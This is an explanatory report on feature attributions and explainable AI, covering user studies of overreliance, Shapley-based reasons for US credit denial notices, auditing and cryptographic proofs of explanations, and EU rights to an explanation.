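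The same review ranks this experiment among the eight studies with the lowest risk of bias, which made up 15.7% of those it covered. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM as highly understandable and trustworthy. A third, with 118 participants who weren't medical experts, compared heatmaps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation with images altered in ways that would have changed the model's answer. The participants preferred the altered images and understood them better. The clinicians' high ratings are compatible with the neurosurgeons' result, because people can like a map that doesn't make them more accurate.

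*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in the study was correct, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have had a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects. The study can show that explanations persuade people to accept good advice, but not whether explanations help them tell good advice from bad.

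### When checking takes little effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an AI's answer easy to check. As Fok and Weld describe the task, a person works with an AI system to solve a maze, and the explanation is a highlighted path to the exit. The person can check the answer by seeing whether the path crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze. In this study, the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

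Overreliance may therefore depend partly on how much effort checking takes. Suppose the AI is wrong in one maze out of five. If a person checks every answer by solving the maze, at two minutes each, catching an error takes ten minutes on average. If they can check by following a highlighted path, at ten seconds each, it takes only 50 seconds. Blind trust is much more understandable in the first case than in the second.

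A legal path proves that the maze has a solution, but if the path is illegal, the maze may still have one. Small changes to the task could remove the benefit of showing a path. Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They expect that showing only the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, because the person would still have to find the other two paths. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the person could compare them. They haven't tested these predictions.

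For many decisions that people want attributions for, no explanation can provide this kind of check, because nobody can confirm in advance that a borrower will repay or that a prisoner will commit another crime. In these cases, it may be more useful to change when people see the model's advice. In the apartment experiments, people corrected the model's errors better when they made their own estimates first, although this result comes from comparing separate experiments. Fok and Weld discuss similar measures that force people to think before they accept an answer, and warn that these take more time and effort.

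### What to measure before showing attributions to users

The test should mainly compare people who see only the model's prediction with people who also see an attribution. Comparing the second group with people who have no AI would credit the attribution with the benefit of the prediction. The test cases need known answers, and the model has to be wrong on enough of them to show how people respond to its errors. A model that is right 90% of the time would make only two or three errors on a random set of 25 scans, so the tester should add more cases that the model gets wrong.

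Testers should also report separately how often people accept correct and wrong advice. Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no decisions, in which the model is right 80 times:

| What people see | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70 | 12 | 78 |
| Prediction and attribution | 76 | 18 | 78 |

The attribution seems to make no difference to accuracy, but with it people accept 90% of the wrong advice instead of 60%. Suppose the model moves to a hospital where it is right in only 60 of 100 cases, and people still accept correct and wrong advice at the same rates. They would make about 68 or 69 right decisions with the prediction alone and 61 with the attribution. The tester should also report that neither group in the table does better than the model alone, which gets 80 right.

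These rates are meaningful only over many cases. Fok and Weld point out that two loan applications can be identical and receive the same advice, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. It makes no sense to say the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other. It is better to ask whether people follow the model in the kinds of cases where it is more likely than they are to be right.

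A third group should receive the prediction with an attribution from a different case. If its members decide as well and feel as confident as those who see the correct attribution, the content of the attribution isn't helping. To test whether people have learned anything about the model, the tester can change a feature, ask them to predict the new output, and then run the model. The tester can ask about trust and confidence last, after people have made their decisions. Recording how long each decision takes is also useful, because an attribution that lets people reach the same accuracy in half the time may still be worth showing.

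## Using attributions as evidence for applicants, auditors and regulators

An applicant denied a loan usually can't access the model that scored the application, so the lender's explanation may be the only evidence they see. US law requires lenders to give reasons for credit denials, and researchers have proposed attribution methods for choosing those reasons. A badly chosen attribution can then lead a lender to give a misleading reason in a legal notice.

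### What a US lender has to disclose

A lender that denies a credit application in the US must give the applicant the "principal reasons" or tell them they have a right to ask for these reasons. The requirement to send this adverse action notice dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Shanklin and colleagues recount that lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Lawmakers also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and be able to correct errors.

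The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

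Lenders may choose the reasons in different ways. If a system awards points for each factor, for example, the CFPB lets the lender compare the applicant's points with the average among either applicants who just passed or all applicants. Suppose someone gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for utilization, the share of available credit in use. If applicants who just passed average 35 and 40, the larger shortfall is in credit history (15 points against 10). If all applicants average 38 and 55, the larger shortfall is in utilization (25 points against 18). Even a simple points system therefore needs a baseline, and the two that the CFPB accepts can rank the reasons differently.

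In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders who use complex algorithms must also give accurate reasons, and in 2023 it issued a second circular on the notices. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The agency said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The regulation and its official interpretation stayed in force.

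A larger change came in April 2026, when a new rule removed the "effects test" (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Under that test, a lending practice could be illegal because of its unequal effects on protected groups, even if the lender didn't intend them. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). It kept the notice duty and the ban on treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. Unequal outcomes alone no longer violate the regulation, so evidence about how a lender reached a particular decision has probably become more important.

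### A Shapley procedure from Wells Fargo

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a procedure for models that are too complex for a table of points. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. The model predicts a probability of default, and the procedure explains its log-odds, f:

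1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments.
3. Run the model on every mixture of the two applicants, in which some groups have the denied applicant's values and the others have the reference's.
4. Calculate each group's Shapley value for f, with the reference applicant as the baseline.
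5. Name the groups with the largest values in the notice.

The third step takes 1,024 runs with ten separate features and 32 with five groups. The calculation is exact, so sampling error can't make repeated calculations differ.

Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on a network trained on simulated data about 50,000 credit card customers. The lender denies anyone whose probability of default is above 25%. The reference applicant, who is at the 75th percentile of each feature, has a 1.6% probability of default. The table shows the attributions for two denied applicants.

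| Group of features | Applicant A (29.4%) | Applicant B (85.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Late payments and amounts past due | 0 | 4.476 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilization | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Difference from the reference | 3.24 | 5.91 |

A two-reason notice would give applicant A a short credit history and recent inquiries, and applicant B late payments and a short credit history.

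How features are grouped affects their values. When Nair and colleagues scored all ten features separately, applicant B's three late-payment features received 1.850, 0.984 and 1.712. These add up to 4.546, not the 4.476 they received as a group, and credit history received 1.565 instead of 1.785. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that lenders can't in general calculate a group's Shapley value by adding up its features' values. A group may also be too broad for a useful notice. For instance, a high value for revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

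The choice of reference matters more. Applicant A's log-odds were −0.88, and the 25% threshold corresponds to −1.10, so A missed approval by only 0.22. That is about 7% of the 3.24 that the attributions divide up, because the reference applicant is far safer than the lender requires. The top reason was credit history, which A can improve only by waiting. But inquiries contributed 1.173 on average, so having fewer of them might have been enough for approval.

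Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it. The CFPB's comparison with applicants who just passed supports this. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, and they consider using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. They worry that this point would differ for every applicant, which could be hard to explain to customers, and that the approval boundary is itself an estimate.

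They also restricted the network so that more late payments or inquiries can never lower the predicted risk. On test data, the restricted network had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.787 for an unrestricted one, so the restriction didn't reduce accuracy here. Unlike attributions, the restriction guarantees applicants that having fewer late payments can never raise their predicted risk, whatever their other features are.

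### When the notice leaves out the most useful correction

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to show how a correctly calculated notice can fail an applicant. A short credit history and high utilization together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments raise the log-odds by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, whatever the other factors are. If each factor is 1 when it counts against the applicant and 0 otherwise, the model is

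f = 4 · history · utilization + 3 · late payments + 2.5 · inquiries.

The applicant has all four problems, and the reference applicant has none.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 equally, so a two-reason notice names late payments and inquiries. But correcting utilization alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of these. If the applicant is 3.5 above the threshold, lowering utilization would be enough for approval, but the applicant would have to correct both named factors to get the same result. If the high utilization is a reporting error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

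Ranking the factors by the last column, which amounts to occlusion, would help here. But it would give both factors zero if either one alone were enough for the whole penalty, as with the earlier applicant whose income and savings were each enough for the full score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement for the Shapley ranking. They argue that the regulation doesn't settle how to divide joint effects, and that a lender who uses Shapley values must justify that choice. The lender can at least calculate both columns from the same runs of the model and look for factors on which the columns differ.

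Applicants could also catch such errors by checking their own data. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and to give them a way to correct it, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). An applicant could then find the wrong utilization figure without relying on the notice.

Anyone who compares explanation tools for lending must also decide what counts as a good reason. FinRegLab, a US research organization, tested such tools in 2023 with the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. Shanklin and colleagues note that these tests used different criteria to assess the reasons. Since criteria for faithfulness can conflict, a tool's success in one test doesn't show whether notices based on its output would help an applicant find an error.

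### Choosing a convenient explanation

A developer debugging a model wants an accurate explanation, but a bank that expects a dispute may prefer one that nobody can contest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a situation adversarial if the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. They argue that methods such as SHAP and LIME can't achieve the law's aims in these situations.

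An explanation helps people challenge a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true. But for a complex model there is usually no single true reason, only different ways of summarizing how the output depends on the features. The provider chooses the method, its settings and, for some methods, the reference data. The provider also influences the exact shape of the boundary between approval and denial by training the model. Each choice can be reasonable, and the recipient can't tell whether the provider made it out of self-interest.

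Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction of one person's income from 12 features. SHAP gave a high score to the first feature, while DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would change the decision, gave its highest score to the ninth. This is a single case, but it is consistent with the wider evidence that attribution methods often disagree.

Changing the reference applicant can change the main reason for a denial. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds for each unit decrease in income and each unit increase in an index of neighborhood risk. A denied applicant's income is 2 units below that of a very safe applicant, but only half a unit below that of someone who barely got approved. The denied applicant's neighborhood index is 1 unit higher than either's. The main reason is therefore income when the reference is the safe applicant (2 against 1), but neighborhood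 when it is the barely approved one (1 against 0.5). A bank that doesn't want to defend its use of neighborhoods can choose the safe applicant as the reference and name income as the main reason without making any calculation error.

Providers can also deliberately make explanations misrepresent a model. Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this, because ordinary choices already give providers enough influence over the explanation. They also don't expect concern for reputation to keep providers honest. People who exchange explanations repeatedly have a reason to tell the truth, since others will trust them less after a false one, but a rejected applicant may deal with the bank only once.

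The US rules restrict these choices but don't remove them. A lender may not leave out a principal reason, but which reasons are principal depends on the method and the reference. Lenders therefore have room to choose a convenient explanation, though this doesn't establish how often they do. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give providers any discretion must forbid such models and require ones that people can interpret directly.

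### Fixing the method and giving auditors access

A less drastic remedy is to settle the method, the reference and the grouping of features before anyone applies. The lender then can't choose a reference to suit a particular denial. It could still choose one that makes income look more important than neighborhood for all applicants, so an outsider, such as a regulator, should approve the choice.

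An auditor who can run the model can check a lender's notice by turning it into a claim such as "with the named factors at the reference values, the model would have approved this application", which takes one run to test. If 299 randomly sampled notices all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the lender's notices would fail.

Passing this check doesn't prove that the lender named the best reasons. The notice about late payments and inquiries passes because correcting both lowers the log-odds by 5.5, and the applicant was only 3.5 above the threshold. The auditor would discover that correcting utilization alone was enough only by also testing the factors the notice left out.

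Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test the decisions directly. In the neighborhood example, the auditor could lower the index for a thousand denied applicants and count how many the model would now approve. The result wouldn't depend on which reference the bank prefers.

Whether such audits take place depends on supervisors. In November 2026, the nonprofit Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group objected that the framework doesn't address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). A week earlier,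 it had called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

### Proving that the lender ran the declared procedure

Lenders usually keep their models confidential, so an applicant can't tell whether the explanation came from the same model as the decision, or whether the lender followed the procedure it declared. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a string the lender publishes in advance that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

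ExpProof applies these tools to LIME:

1. The bank commits to its model's weights and to a secret random number. It also commits to LIME's settings or publishes them.
2. The applicant sends their data and a random number of their own.
3. The bank combines the two random numbers to generate the altered copies of the input, so neither side can choose copies that suit it.
4. The bank runs the model on the copies, fits the linear model, and sends the applicant the prediction, the explanation and a proof.
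5. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

To prove that a linear fit is good enough, the bank supplies a lower bound on the error that any linear fit could achieve. If the bank's fit has an error of 10.02 and no fit can get below 10.00, its error is within 0.02 of the lowest possible. Checking these two numbers takes much less work than repeating the search for the best fit.

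Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard income and credit datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 altered copies per explanation. For neural networks, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half on a large server, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 hidden units, and converting their weights to a format the proof software could handle lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. At 1.17 minutes per proof, one of the averages they report, a lender with 10,000 denials would need one such server for about eight days.

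The altered copies give LIME little information when they all get the same decision as the applicant. Yadav and colleagues therefore also tested a variant that moves away from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed. Its explanations matched the model's decisions at least as well as ordinary LIME's, but each proof took 4.85 minutes.

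Even someone who distrusts the bank can verify, in the strict sense, the claim that this explanation is what LIME produces with these settings on the committed model. But the proof covers only the calculation. It would still succeed if the settings were badly chosen or the applicant's data contained a wrong utilization figure. It also can't establish that LIME describes the model faithfully or that the explanation names the principal reasons. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't protect applicants from a model that someone has corrupted during training. To rule that out, the bank would also have to prove how it trained the model.

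### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's leading judgment on explanations came from the Court of Justice on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know how the firm had reached it. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article by SmarterArticles, describes the ruling. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the firm has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough.

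The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. Shapley values don't provide this. In the example by Shanklin and colleagues, utilization has a Shapley value of 2, but correcting it lowers the log-odds by 4. To follow the Court's suggestion, a lender would have to change the applicant's data and run the model again.

The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A judge or official can therefore examine information withheld from the applicant, but may need technical help to use it.

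The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the Court ruled that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily enough. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, goes further and covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also ask for a person to step in and a review of the decision.

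Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that evaluate creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly serious effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to an explanation is in a separate article, so the new dates don't by themselves determine when applicants can rely on it.
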